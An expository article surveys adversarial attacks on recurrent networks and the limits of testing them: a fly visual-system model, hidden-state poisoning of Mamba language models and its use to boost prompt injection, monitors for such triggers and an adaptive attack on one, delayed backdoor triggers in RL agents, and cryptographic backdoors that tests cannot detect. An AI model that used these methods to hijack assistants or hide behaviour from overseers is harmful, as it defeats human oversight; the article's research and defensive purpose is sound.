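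The effect was largely the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Feedback has ample time to act in 800 milliseconds without a mask, so it evidently didn't undo the effect for most of these images. People were still more robust than the artificial networks, since images typically had to be changed about twice as much to disrupt people to the same degree.

It is less clear whether these answers count as errors. An adversarial change is supposed to leave the true class intact, but at length 30 an attacker may be able to draw in parts of another animal, and an observer who then reports that animal may be seeing the image correctly. Guo and colleagues cite work showing that pasting an object into a photograph can fool people at lengths above 20. Blending in a real image of the target category had no such effect at length 30, so the robust network's changes were far more effective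 at the same length.

### A recurrent ReLU network based on a fly

A model of a brain circuit makes true white-box attacks possible. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, attacked FlyNet, a model of the fruit fly's motion-detection system. Its 45,669 neurons and 1.51 million connections come from a connectome, a map of the synapses between nerve cells. Each neuron's voltage h_i follows

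τ_i · dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j w_ij · ReLU(h_j) + b_i + l_i

where τ_i sets its speed, b_i is its resting level and l_i is the light it receives, if any. FlyNet is therefore a recurrent ReLU network, though most of its signals travel forwards. Training on film scenes set only 734 numbers, such as the neurons' speeds and the strengths of different types of connection.

The experimenters simulated objects flying towards the observer. A separate small network used the activity of FlyNet's T4 and T5 neurons, which detect the direction of motion, to decide at each moment whether the object would hit. The attack changed the pattern on the object's surface, which stayed fixed as the object approached. The simulated scene was also differentiable, so the gradient could pass back through the decision network, FlyNet's time steps and the image of the object to the surface pattern.

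Garcia-Duran and colleagues score robustness by averaging accuracy over a range of perturbation strengths, so a network that is always right scores 1. FlyNet scored 0.989 with random noise on the object's surface and stayed accurate under flicker, camera shake and noise across the whole scene. Continuous-time dynamics help smooth out disturbances that change from frame to frame. A feed-forward convolutional network also became more robust to all the common disturbances when it received 5 or 10 frames instead of 2, so recurrence isn't essential for this.

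FlyNet did much worse against PGD, which kept the surface pattern equally constant but optimised it. The table compares FlyNet with two recurrent controls and the two-frame convolutional network:

| Network | Connections | Trained numbers | PGD, Euclidean limit | PGD, per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 1.51 million | 734 | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| Dense recurrent control | 7.51 million | 11,593 | 0.537 | 0.658 |
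| Sparse recurrent control | 1.51 million | 1.51 million | 0.616 | 0.675 |
| Two-frame convolutional network | – | 414,064 | 0.385 | 0.592 |

The two controls had the same type of dynamics and input as FlyNet but lacked its detailed wiring. Both were more robust than FlyNet under every adversarial attack, including black-box and transferred attacks, so the fly's wiring gave no visible protection. FlyNet was also no more robust to PGD than the feed-forward network. Its advantage was that it needed less than 1% of that network's computation.

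We can't conclude from this that the wiring causes the weakness. The sparse control had about 2,000 times as many trained parameters as FlyNet and received extra training after the experimenters removed most of its connections. The experimenters also tested only one trained network per architecture, so the error bars don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. FlyNet was a hybrid of two trained versions, because no single version had the right direction preferences in all its T4 and T5 neurons.

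### An attack that reverses apparent motion

Garcia-Duran and colleagues traced FlyNet's failure to a statistic that fly motion detectors are known to respond to. Let C_i be the brightness at one point relative to the average, and C_j the brightness at a neighbouring point farther from the centre of the view. The statistic is the average over time and over pairs of neighbours of

C_i(t − τ) · C_j(t) − C_j(t − τ) · C_i(t)

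where τ is now a short delay. If a bright spot moves outwards from i to j during the delay, the first product is positive and the second is zero. A positive average thus indicates an approaching object, and a negative one indicates contraction.

If the spot changes from bright to dark on the way, the first product becomes negative. This sign change underlies the reverse-phi illusion, in which people, macaques and flies see a moving pattern go backwards when its contrast flips between frames. FlyNet's estimated probability of a hit also dropped sharply whenever the object's contrast flipped, even when the pattern on the object was familiar.

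A fixed pattern can have the same effect without flickering. For regular stripes with period λ that move outwards by a distance s during the delay, the statistic is proportional to

sin(2πd/λ) · sin(2πs/λ)

where d is the distance between neighbouring points. If d is less than half a period, the result is negative whenever s is between half a period and a full period. Wheels can seem to turn backwards on film for a similar reason.

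The textures that fooled FlyNet pushed the statistic close to its reverse-phi value. To test whether this was enough to cause the failure, the experimenters optimised textures for the statistic alone, using a delay of 80 milliseconds and no information from the network. Minimising the statistic reduced the estimated probability of a hit to about 0.3, while maximising it kept the probability above 0.8. They also found textures close to the adversarial ones that restored the correct answer. These were just as far from the training textures, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure.

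The neural evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker. The adversarial textures moved T4 and T5 activity only about 20% of the way from the normal response to the reverse-phi response, and the textures that restored the correct answer moved it 15% of the way. The experiment with the statistic is more convincing, but it shows only that reversing the statistic can fool FlyNet, not that every successful attack reverses it. The study didn't show the textures to live flies, which have other collision-detecting neurons that FlyNet lacks.

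### More passes through RAFT

The same study also tested recurrence of a different kind. RAFT is a network that estimates motion between two frames and then refines its estimate by running the same recurrent unit several times on the same input. FlyNet, by contrast, updates its state once per frame. Garcia-Duran and colleagues ran RAFT with 1, 6 and 12 passes. They also trained a version called hexRAFT, which received the same coarse hexagonal input as FlyNet:

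| Network and PGD limit | 1 pass | 6 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, Euclidean | 0.625 | 0.657 | 0.766 |
| RAFT, per pixel | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.793 |
| hexRAFT, Euclidean | 0.531 | 0.516 | 0.524 |
| hexRAFT, per pixel | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.632 |

More refinement passes made RAFT more robust to white-box attacks, but not to transferred textures or to NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from random changes. In hexRAFT, more passes had little or inconsistent effect. Repeated refinement alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit, which may depend on RAFT's more detailed input or its different training.

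One possible explanation is gradient masking, since each extra pass makes the unrolled network deeper. Garcia-Duran and colleagues don't discuss this, but the scores under the per-pixel limit are consistent with it. With 12 passes, textures made on other networks lowered RAFT's score to 0.741, while PGD with RAFT's own gradients lowered it only to 0.793. PGD should be the stronger attack, so this is a warning sign of masking. With 6 passes, PGD was stronger, lowering the score to 0.703, compared with 0.744 for the textures made on other networks.

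Another white-box attack, which balances the size of the change against success instead of setting a fixed limit on size, supports the same conclusion. It reached the target of fooling the network on 80% of frames with 1 and 6 passes, but never with 12.

RAFT's extra robustness may still be real, because the black-box tests were weak. NES used only 15 samples per step to estimate a gradient over 16,384 texture values, so it could easily have missed changes that would have strengthened the attack. Starting PGD from the transferred textures, or computing its gradients through fewer passes, would help distinguish real robustness from gradient masking. Repeating the test on several trained copies of RAFT and hexRAFT would show whether the difference between them is larger than the random variation between training runs.

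## Attacks that act through memory

The patterns that fooled FlyNet stayed on the approaching object the whole time. If a network carries its state from one input to the next, an attacker may need to alter only a few inputs. The effect can continue after the altered inputs end, and the attacker can choose the moment when the state is easiest to change. The attack can also erase something the network stored earlier.

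### Flipping the latch with a short pulse

The one-number latch, with its update s ← c(2s + x − 0.5), shows all three effects. Suppose it rests at 0 and an attacker holds the input at height p for k steps. The first step raises the state to p − 0.5. Each further step doubles the state and adds p − 0.5 again, so until the state reaches its ceiling of 1,

s = (2^k − 1) · (p − 0.5)

The latch completes the switch by itself if s is above 0.5 when the pulse ends, so the pulse flips it permanently if

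p > 0.5 + 0.5/(2^k − 1)

The threshold per step is 1.00 for a one-step pulse, 0.67 for two steps and 0.57 for three, and it approaches 0.5 as the pulse gets longer. An attacker with a limit on each step should therefore use a long pulse. If the limit is on the total, a single step is better, because the total needed rises from 1.00 for one step to 1.33 for two and 1.71 for three.

Timing also matters. An input of 0.9 followed by 0.4 flips the latch, but 0.4 followed by 0.9 does not. The loop doubles its existing state, so an earlier input has more effect. In a loop that shrinks its state, the latest input would have the most effect.

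Recovery depends on how many clean steps follow a pulse. A single step at 0.9 raises the state to 0.4, which then falls to 0.3, 0.1 and 0 over the next three clean steps. A second pulse after one or two clean steps flips the latch because enough of the state remains. An attacker who always waits three clean steps between pulses will never succeed, because the state returns to 0 each time.

The latch is symmetrical, so a negative pulse of the same height and length switches it from 1 to 0. The state is then 0 whatever it was before, so no later input can recover the lost bit.

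### One altered frame out of forty

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, looked for lasting effects in video classifiers that process each frame with a convolutional network and combine the results with a recurrent one. They altered only the first few frames of 40-frame clips. Altering eight frames fooled the network on every clip, altering four fooled it on 91.8% and altering one fooled it on 59.7%. Fewer frames required larger changes, and the average change per pixel rose from 0.61 for eight frames to 1.93 for one.

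The network also labelled each frame in turn, and it kept mislabelling the clean frames that followed the altered ones. In one of four published examples, it labelled the last four frames correctly again, so the effect could fade.

Wei and colleagues attribute the success of their attack to recurrent memory, and report that a version of the network that averaged over frames was harder to fool. But a one-frame attack doesn't need memory to work, since Mu and colleagues' attack worked better on the feed-forward I3D than on an LSTM model. The two studies' results also differ on which recurrent network is most vulnerable. Wei and colleagues found the LSTM and GRU easier to fool than a plain recurrent network, and suggested that their longer memory was the reason. In Mu and colleagues' transfer tests, the plain network was the easiest of the three to fool.

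### Overwriting the state of a language model

A language model built only from state-space layers retains information about earlier text only in its state. At each step, Mamba multiplies the components of its state by factors a_t, which it computes from the current token (a word or part of a word). Tokens that make a_t small erase the old state and replace it with new content. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studied whether an attacker could erase the information about earlier text by inserting a short phrase made of such tokens.

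Suppose that every token in the phrase shrinks the old state to at most ρ times its size, with ρ below 1. After L tokens, at most ρ^L of the old state remains. If the last token adds a contribution of size m, this contribution exceeds what is left of the old state h once

L > log(‖h‖/m) / log(1/ρ)

For a state 100 times as large as m, this takes 4 tokens at ρ = 0.3 and 44 at ρ = 0.9. Contraction limited the damage from old errors in the section on unrolling, but here it helps the attacker. In Mamba, however, every token has a factor below 1, so ordinary text satisfies the same condition. The bound shows that enough text will overwrite the state, but an experiment is needed to tell whether a short phrase does so unusually fast.

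In one such experiment, a search built six-token phrases by trying 1,000 random tokens at each position. After the best phrase, the first layer's state was almost the same whether or not other text had come before the phrase (a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction). But most phrases optimised for this layer harmed the model's answers less than phrases written by hand, so overwriting the first layer's state is not enough for a strong attack.

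The main experiment measured whether models could still answer questions about the earlier text. Each prompt contained the abstract of a scientific paper, then one of seven handwritten trigger phrases or none, then six unrelated abstracts and finally true-or-false questions about the first one. Some triggers told the model to forget, and others imitated a system message or an answer the model had already given. The skill score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers:

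| Model | Type | No trigger | Mean over seven triggers | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | state-space | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-2.8b | transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Mamba's score fell by 62% on average, which corresponds to a drop in accuracy from about 62% to 55%; guessing gives 50%. Five of the seven triggers had a statistically significant effect.

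It is less clear that the difference between the models comes from their architecture. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but it was already close to guessing, so its score could hardly fall. SmolLM3's score had room to fall and hardly changed, but SmolLM3 is also a far more capable model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a model with a perfect score may lose some information before it gets a question wrong. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no fine-tuned Mamba of similar size that would make a fair comparison.

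One of their controls rules out the simplest alternative, that Mamba was obeying an instruction to forget. A fake answer stating that the model had deleted the earlier text lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, and a matching answer stating that it had kept the text still lowered accuracy by 5.4. The format of a finished answer therefore accounts for most of the drop. This is compatible with overwriting, but also with the format confusing models that haven't been fine-tuned, whatever their architecture.

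Mamba-2, a later version, had a skill score of only 0.117 without a trigger, and the seven triggers sometimes raised it. A search guided by another language model then tried 95 phrases, and 37 of them reduced the score to zero. This was also a small fall in absolute terms, because Mamba-2 started at about 56% accuracy.

### Hybrid models and monitors

Hybrid models mix state-space layers with attention layers, which can directly access every earlier token and retrieve what the state has lost. This probably explains why the seven triggers did not harm Jamba, even though seven-eighths of its layers are Mamba. Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid based on Mamba-2, resisted six of the seven triggers, but the other lowered its score from 0.89 to 0.68.

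Le Mercier and colleagues found a larger effect when they combined similar phrases with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a new instruction in the text. Putting a combination of these phrases before the injected instruction raised its success rate against Jamba from 0.49 to 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate rose from 0.40 to 0.51 for the smaller of two Llama transformers and fell from 0.27 to 0.17 for the larger. They conclude that overwriting makes hybrids easier to hijack. But a fake answer alone raised the success rate by a factor of about 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama, which has no state to overwrite. The larger Llama became more resistant only when the prefix also included a command to ignore the model's instructions.

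A software error complicates two other results. For some triggers, the program that extracted the models' answers cut off their first letters and counted correct answers as wrong. An appendix attributes Mamba's zero score for a special token that marks the end of a text to this error. The only trigger that reduced Jamba's score to zero contained the same token, so that score may also be the result of the error.

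The error also seems to affect a reported correlation of −0.97 between Mamba's score and the strength of activity in its 29th block just after the trigger. The published values give that correlation only if one trigger's score is 0, the incorrect value produced by the error. With the corrected score of 0.275, the correlation is about −0.1.

Monitoring the model's internal activity may still work, because a detector can recognise triggers without predicting the damage they do. In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) trained a classifier to spot malicious tokens from the activity they cause in Mamba. It identified altered résumés with an F1 score of 99.3% (F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms). The score fell to 91.6% for triggers structured differently from those in training. All the tests used the same 15 handwritten triggers, so they don't show how well the detector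 would work against triggers designed to evade it.

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors the factor a_t instead. Half of the stored signal remains after 34 tokens when a_t is 0.98, but less than a third remains after one token when it is 0.32. The monitor's F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.84 when the attacker adapted to it. According to a theorem in the paper, outputs alone cannot reveal every such attack, but the proof assumes that any value of a_t can be produced by some sequence of tokens.

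### How a robot recovers after an attack

A language model can't reread a text it has lost, but a robot receives a new camera image at every step. World-model agents combine such images with a recurrent state that represents their surroundings, and learn to predict how that state will change. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four agents based on Dreamer, a widely used design, on 20 simulated tasks such as pressing a button or balancing a pole. They altered the camera images with FGSM and PGD, using five objectives. Some aimed to disrupt the choice of action or lower the agent's estimate of future reward, and others targeted the recurrent state itself.

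Attacks on the estimated reward were the most damaging in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, compared with only eight for attacks aimed at the state. Memory may still be important, since every altered image also changes the state.

To study timing, they attacked only some of the frames, on four of the 20 tasks. The table gives scores for two agents, averaged over the five objectives and a range of perturbation sizes. A perfect score is 1:

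| Frames altered | R2-Dreamer | R2-Dreamer, random noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE | Dreamer-InfoNCE, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| First half | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Second half | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Every 2nd | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Every 4th | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Every 6th | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Attacks on the first half of an episode did more harm than attacks on the second half, even though both altered the same number of frames. Zhang, Tan and colleagues infer that early errors stay in the agent's memory. That may be part of the explanation, but the attacks also push the simulated robot off course. A robot that has fallen over by the halfway point loses reward while it gets up, even if its memory is intact. Replacing the agent's internal state at the halfway point with the one from an undisturbed run, while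 leaving the robot where it is, would help separate the two causes.

They also describe the attack on all frames as compounding, but the numbers don't clearly support this. Assuming R2-Dreamer scores about 0.96 without an attack, it loses 0.25 when only the first half of the episode is attacked and 0.18 when only the second half is. These losses add up to 0.43, almost the same as the 0.44 it loses when the whole episode is attacked. Dreamer-InfoNCE's losses add up in the same way.

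The gaps between attacks matter more. Altering every second frame lowers R2-Dreamer's performance about half as much as altering every frame, but altering every fourth frame lowers it by only 0.03, far less than a quarter of the drop from altering every frame. The agent evidently recovers from most of each disturbance during the three clean frames in between, much as the latch returns to 0 after a pulse of 0.9. The robot's inertia may also contribute, since one wrong movement among several good ones hardly changes its path.

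The altered images also transferred between agents. On one task, where an arm reaches for a target, images made on Dreamer-InfoNCE lowered the other agents' scores by about 0.76 relative to a perfect score, and those made on Dreamer lowered them by about 0.55. All four agents share the same basic design, so these results provide little evidence about transfer from a feed-forward network to a recurrent one.

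### Triggers that the network remembers

In a feed-forward classifier, a backdoor acts only while its trigger is visible. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) describes one that acts after the trigger has gone. The LSTM agent had to cross a grid without falling into holes, and could see only the squares next to it. In some training episodes, a coloured patch appeared for one step at a random time. From then on, the agent earned its reward by reaching the attacker's destination instead of the user's.

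On a grid of 19 by 19 squares with 19 holes, the trained agent reached the user's destination in 96.2% of trials without the patch, compared with 99.5% for a normal agent. When the patch appeared for one step, the trained agent went to the attacker's destination in 99.4% of trials.

Some of the agent's units behaved like the latch. Their values left the normal range when the patch appeared and stayed outside it for a long time, which no unit did in the normal agent. When the experimenters changed these values by hand, the agent switched destinations but still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that a few units stored the destination.

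A switch stored in memory can also flip by accident. On an empty grid of 23 by 23 squares, the agent always went to the attacker's destination even though the patch never appeared. The same units had drifted out of their normal range after about 23 steps. The agent had trained on smaller grids with holes, so the long, monotonous walk was unfamiliar. Yang, Iyer and colleagues point out that an attacker could use such sequences of ordinary observations as adversarial examples.

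They also describe variants that would be harder to trace. A second trigger could switch the agent back to normal, or the agent could remember the trigger but act on it only when an important decision arises. As a defence, they suggest monitoring the agent's internal state and resetting it when it leaves its normal range. But normal agents may also need long-lasting values for some tasks, and a reset erases useful memories along with the memory of the trigger.

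The trigger can also be spread over time. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a pattern across successive observations, such as a drop of more than 0.4 from one reading to the next combined with conditions on the neighbouring readings, so that each reading looks normal by itself. They planted the backdoor in an LSTM that assigns computing jobs to machines by reversing its rewards for a set number of steps after the pattern. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, and the network kept 97.8% accuracy on normal data. The pattern and the effect each lasted at most ten steps, because training LSTMs to remember for longer is harder. A feed-forward network that received the last few readings together could also detect the pattern, but it couldn't continue the effect once the pattern had left that window.

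In competitive games, the trigger can be a sequence of moves by the opponent, as in the attacks that *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) tries to counter. The paper treats whether the trigger has occurred as part of the game's state. Under that description, the agent's choice depends only on the current state, so the memory could in principle be in the game instead of the network.

A delayed backdoor needs memory, so *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) adds it separately to pre-trained models. Its prototype has a module that counts how often the trigger has appeared and a controller that suppresses the malicious behaviour until the count is high enough. An inspector might notice the extra module, but a recurrent network can use its ordinary state to count instead.

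### When memory protects

Memory can also make a network harder to fool, because it lets the network compare a false input with earlier inputs. Suppose a network keeps a running average, h ← 0.9h + 0.1x. One reading that is too high by 1 moves the average by only 0.1, while ten in a row move it by 0.65. Like the latch, the average resists brief disturbances better than long ones.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, describe an agent on a grid that has to reach a target and avoid traps while an attacker can shift its reported position by one square. The policy that is best when reports are accurate uses only the current report, and under this attack it repeatedly walks into a trap. A policy with eight internal states, computed for this particular attacker, almost always reaches the target, but a different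 pattern of false reports might still mislead it.

They then trained simulated robots with and without memory. The table shows the lowest reward under any of six types of attack, for the median agent of 21 in each case. "Adversarial" means that an attacking network learned alongside the agent during training:

| Task | Feed-forward, ordinary | LSTM, ordinary | Feed-forward, adversarial | LSTM, adversarial |
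|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

With ordinary training, memory made little difference, and on HalfCheetah the LSTM did worse. With adversarial training, the LSTM had the higher reward on all four tasks, although rewards varied so much between episodes that the difference on HalfCheetah is not convincing. An agent apparently has to encounter false observations in training to learn to use its memory against them.

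These results may somewhat overstate the LSTM's robustness. The proof that the learned attacker can find the worst possible attack covers only agents whose choices depend on the current observation alone. Against an agent with memory, the strongest attacker may also need to know the agent's internal state to choose when a false observation would do the most harm.

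## What tests of inputs and outputs miss when answers depend on history

A tester can check a feed-forward classifier one input at a time, in any order, and each result remains valid. If a network keeps its state from one input to the next, testing it on a photograph shows only how it responds to that photograph after one particular history.

A device with ten possible inputs and no memory needs ten tests. If it has memory, its answer could differ after any of the ten billion possible sequences of ten inputs. A tester who resets the latch to 0 before every query and tries only single inputs below 1 will never see it switch. The tester could conclude that it has no memory, although two inputs of 0.7 in a row would switch it permanently.

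### One image with two labels

When people watch a drawing of a man's face turn gradually into a kneeling woman, they notice the change at a different picture than when they watch the series backwards. Psychologists call this perceptual hysteresis. Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, looked for the same effect in small vision networks with two convolutional ReLU layers. The networks had lateral connections, top-down connections or both.

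The networks learned to classify handwritten digits from images that each stayed the same for all 21 time steps. For the test, an image generator produced 45 sequences of 40 frames in which one digit gradually turned into another. The networks saw one frame per step, first in order and then in reverse.

In all 45 sequences, the labels depended on the direction. In about half of them, the network gave only the labels of the two digits involved, while in the others it also gave labels of other digits. Ernst and colleagues could measure the gap between the two switching points in the sequences with only two labels. The gap averaged 9.4 frames with lateral connections, 8.9 with top-down connections and 5.9 with both.

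A test on isolated images would have missed the label's dependence on earlier frames, because each run would start from a state of zero and give one label per frame. In the sequences with a measurable gap, the network with lateral connections gave about nine of the 40 frames a different label on the way back than on the way forwards. An attacker who controls the preceding frames could therefore choose between the two labels without changing a pixel of the current frame, but only where the frame is ambiguous.

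The 9.4-frame gap could come from two stable states, like the latch's, or from a simple lag. Because the image changed at every step, a network that reacted 4.7 frames late in both directions would produce the same gap. Ernst and colleagues report that a simple filter with such a lag doesn't reproduce the shape of the networks' responses. Holding one of the middle frames still would be a more direct test, because the two labels would agree after a few steps if the networks merely lagged, but would stay different if they had two stable states.

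### Moore's experiments on sequential machines

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs alone. His machines have a finite number of internal states, and the current state and input determine the next state. According to *Nets with circles and finite-state machines* (2002), Marvin Minsky showed in 1967 that neural networks with loops are equivalent to such machines, so Moore's theory also applies to recurrent networks.

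Two states are distinguishable if some sequence of inputs produces different outputs depending on which state the machine starts in. Suppose the latch outputs 1 when its state is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The states 0 and 0.4 both output 0, but an input of 0.6 takes them to 0.1 and 0.9, which output 0 and 1. If a machine has r states and every pair is distinguishable, any two can be told apart with a sequence of r − 1 inputs, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*. Some machines require a sequence that long.

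Even someone who knows the machine's complete design may be unable to find out which state it started in, because each test changes the state. Consider a machine with three states and two inputs, a and b:

| Starting state | Output and next state after a | Output and next state after b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, moves to 3 | 0, moves to 2 |
| 2 | 0, moves to 3 | 1, moves to 1 |
| 3 | 1, moves to 1 | 1, moves to 1 |

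For any two states, at least one input tells them apart. But if the tester tries input a first and sees 0, the machine is in state 3 whether it started in 1 or 2, and no later input can reveal which. Starting with input b causes the same problem for states 2 and 3. A second copy of the machine in the same starting state would solve this, because the tester could try a on one copy and b on the other. Anyone investigating a recurrent network after a failure should therefore save its internal state before sending it any queries, so that each test can start from that state.

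Moore's second theorem concerns machines whose design the tester doesn't know. Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that for any finite set of experiments on a machine, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in further experiments. The transitions that the tester saw may be only part of a larger machine, so experiments can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more.

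In a teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a student spends an hour pressing two buttons on a box. One button always turns a light on and the other always turns it off. A machine with two states explains everything the student saw, but so does a machine that also counts the presses and stops working after the millionth. Fields points out that, under the theorem, experiments can't establish that the simpler model is complete, though anyone can still use it.

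### The combination lock

Even when the tester knows the number of states, a hidden behaviour can take many tests to find. In *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis credits Moore with the standard worst case, a machine that works like a combination lock. A lock that accepts ten different symbols and opens after a secret sequence of eight needs nine states, one for each number of correct symbols so far, from zero to eight. It outputs 0 in the first eight states and 1 in the last.

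No single symbol opens the lock from its starting state, so testing all ten symbols finds nothing. The output after seven correct symbols is the same as after none, so the tester can't tell when they are close. There are 10⁸ possible eight-symbol sequences, and in the worst case the tester has to try them all. A million random sequences have only about a 1% chance of including the right one. At 1,000 sequences per second, a complete search takes 28 hours. A 12-symbol secret would take up to 32 years, and an eight-word secret from a vocabulary of 50,000 words would have about 4 × 10³⁷ possible sequences.

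Eight ReLUs are enough to build this lock as a recurrent network:

h_i(t) = ReLU(h_{i−1}(t−1) + x_i(t) − 1), for i = 1 to 8

Here x_i(t) is 1 if the current symbol is the i-th symbol of the secret and 0 otherwise, and h_0 is always 1. Each unit becomes active only if the previous unit was active and the right symbol has just arrived. The final unit is therefore active only if the last eight symbols were the secret. Connecting the final unit to a latch would keep the lock open afterwards.

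Gradients don't help an attacker much here. If two or more of the eight symbols are wrong, at least one ReLU in the chain receives −1, where the function is flat, so the gradient of the output with respect to the whole sequence is exactly zero. But an attacker who has the weights doesn't need a gradient, because the connections from the symbols to the units reveal the secret.

A feed-forward network that received all eight symbols together could contain the same secret, and it would also have 10⁸ possible inputs. But a tester can tell from the size of that network's input how many symbols can matter. A recurrent network is harder to test because its inputs don't show how far back its memory goes.

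### Complete tests and what they cost

Engineers who test telephone switches and communication protocols face the same problem and use a method called conformance testing. The tester has a complete specification of a machine and checks whether a black box matches it. Lee and Yannakakis note in *Conformance Testing* that this is impossible without assumptions. The usual ones are that every state of the specification can be reached from every other, that all its states are distinguishable, that the black box doesn't change during the test, and that it has no more states than the specification.

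Under these assumptions, a finite test can detect every possible fault. It is simplest if the machine has a reset that always works. For each state and input in the specification, the tester:

1. resets the machine and enters the inputs that should lead to that state;
2. enters the input under test and checks the output;
3. enters a further sequence to check that the machine has reached the right next state, and repeats the whole procedure with other sequences until they rule out every other state.

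A machine with n states and p inputs has pn transitions to check. Each may need up to n − 1 sequences, and each run takes at most about 2n steps, so the total length is on the order of pn³. For nine states and ten inputs, pn³ is 7,290. This is far below 10⁸ because the tester already knows from the specification which combination should open the lock and only has to confirm it.

The test must be much longer if the black box may have states that the specification lacks. According to Yannakakis, allowing for k extra states multiplies the test's length by pᵏ. Suppose the specification describes a device with one state that always outputs 0, while the real device may have up to eight more states. With p = 10, the test becomes 10⁸ times as long, the same factor as for the lock.

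Most machines are easier to test than the worst case. Yannakakis reports that for almost all specifications, the length of a complete test grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions, if the black box has no extra states. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, no algorithm can identify every machine with an unknown number of states, but a large share of these machines can be identified. These results are reassuring about accidental faults but not about backdoors, because an attacker can choose a hard case.

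Testing is much easier when the tester can read the machine's internal state. Lee and Yannakakis describe machines that report their current state on request. If the combination lock did this, the tester could find each symbol in turn by trying all ten, and would need at most 80 attempts. An output that showed progress, such as a confidence score that rose with each correct symbol, would help just as much.

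Neural networks rarely meet the assumptions of conformance testing. They usually have no complete specification, and those that keep learning change during the test. They also have too many possible states to list. A network that carries 64 numbers of 32 bits each could have up to 2²⁰⁴⁸, or more than 10⁶¹⁶.

If a network is contracting, a tester can rely on a limit on its memory instead of a limit on its number of states. If each update at least halves the distance between any two states, less than 1% of the original distance remains after seven steps. With ten possible input symbols, testing all 10⁷ sequences of length seven then covers longer histories too, except where the remaining difference could change the answer. If each update leaves up to 90% of the distance, the same reduction can take 44 steps, which would require testing 10⁴⁴ sequences. The tester also needs to know that the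 network is contracting, which no finite set of queries can establish.

### A network with unlimited memory

Real networks have a finite number of states because computers store numbers with finite precision. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that without this limit, a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Their units use the function c from the latch, which keeps every value between 0 and 1.

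The main trick is to store a whole stack of bits in one number, s. Each bit becomes a digit in base 4, where 1 stands for a zero and 3 stands for a one. The network can then use simple arithmetic to change the stack:

- To add a bit b to the top, it replaces s with s/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- To read the top bit, it computes c(4s − 2).
- To remove the top bit b, it replaces s with 4s − (2b + 1).

For example, a stack with a one on top of a zero is stored as 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Reading it gives c(1.25) = 1. Removing the one leaves 0.25, and reading again gives c(−1) = 0. Two such stacks can replace the tape of a Turing machine, and the rest of the network acts as the machine's control unit.

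Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it will ever produce a particular output, even with access to all the weights. Such an algorithm could solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

But the proof depends on exact arithmetic and unlimited time. Each stored bit takes two binary digits, so an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, which has 24 binary digits of precision, holds only about 12 bits. A tester can find out whether one input sequence leads to a certain output within a million steps by running the network. Even without a step limit, the question can be answered in principle on a real computer, because a machine with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself if its input stays constant. The theorem also concerns networks with suitably chosen weights, and doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks that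 compute in this way.

### Backdoors that tests can't find, even without memory

Testers can also miss hidden behaviour that doesn't depend on memory. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor that lets it change the decision on any application by slightly altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. They prove that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, such backdoors can be undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power.

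The most general method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Without the key, a tester can't find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The other two methods hide the backdoor from testers who have the weights, but they work only for certain simple feed-forward models:

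| Method | Which classifiers it covers | What the tester may see | What must be hard to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | any | answers to queries | inverting some function that is easy to compute |
| Random Fourier features | one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | weights and training data | certain problems about lattices |
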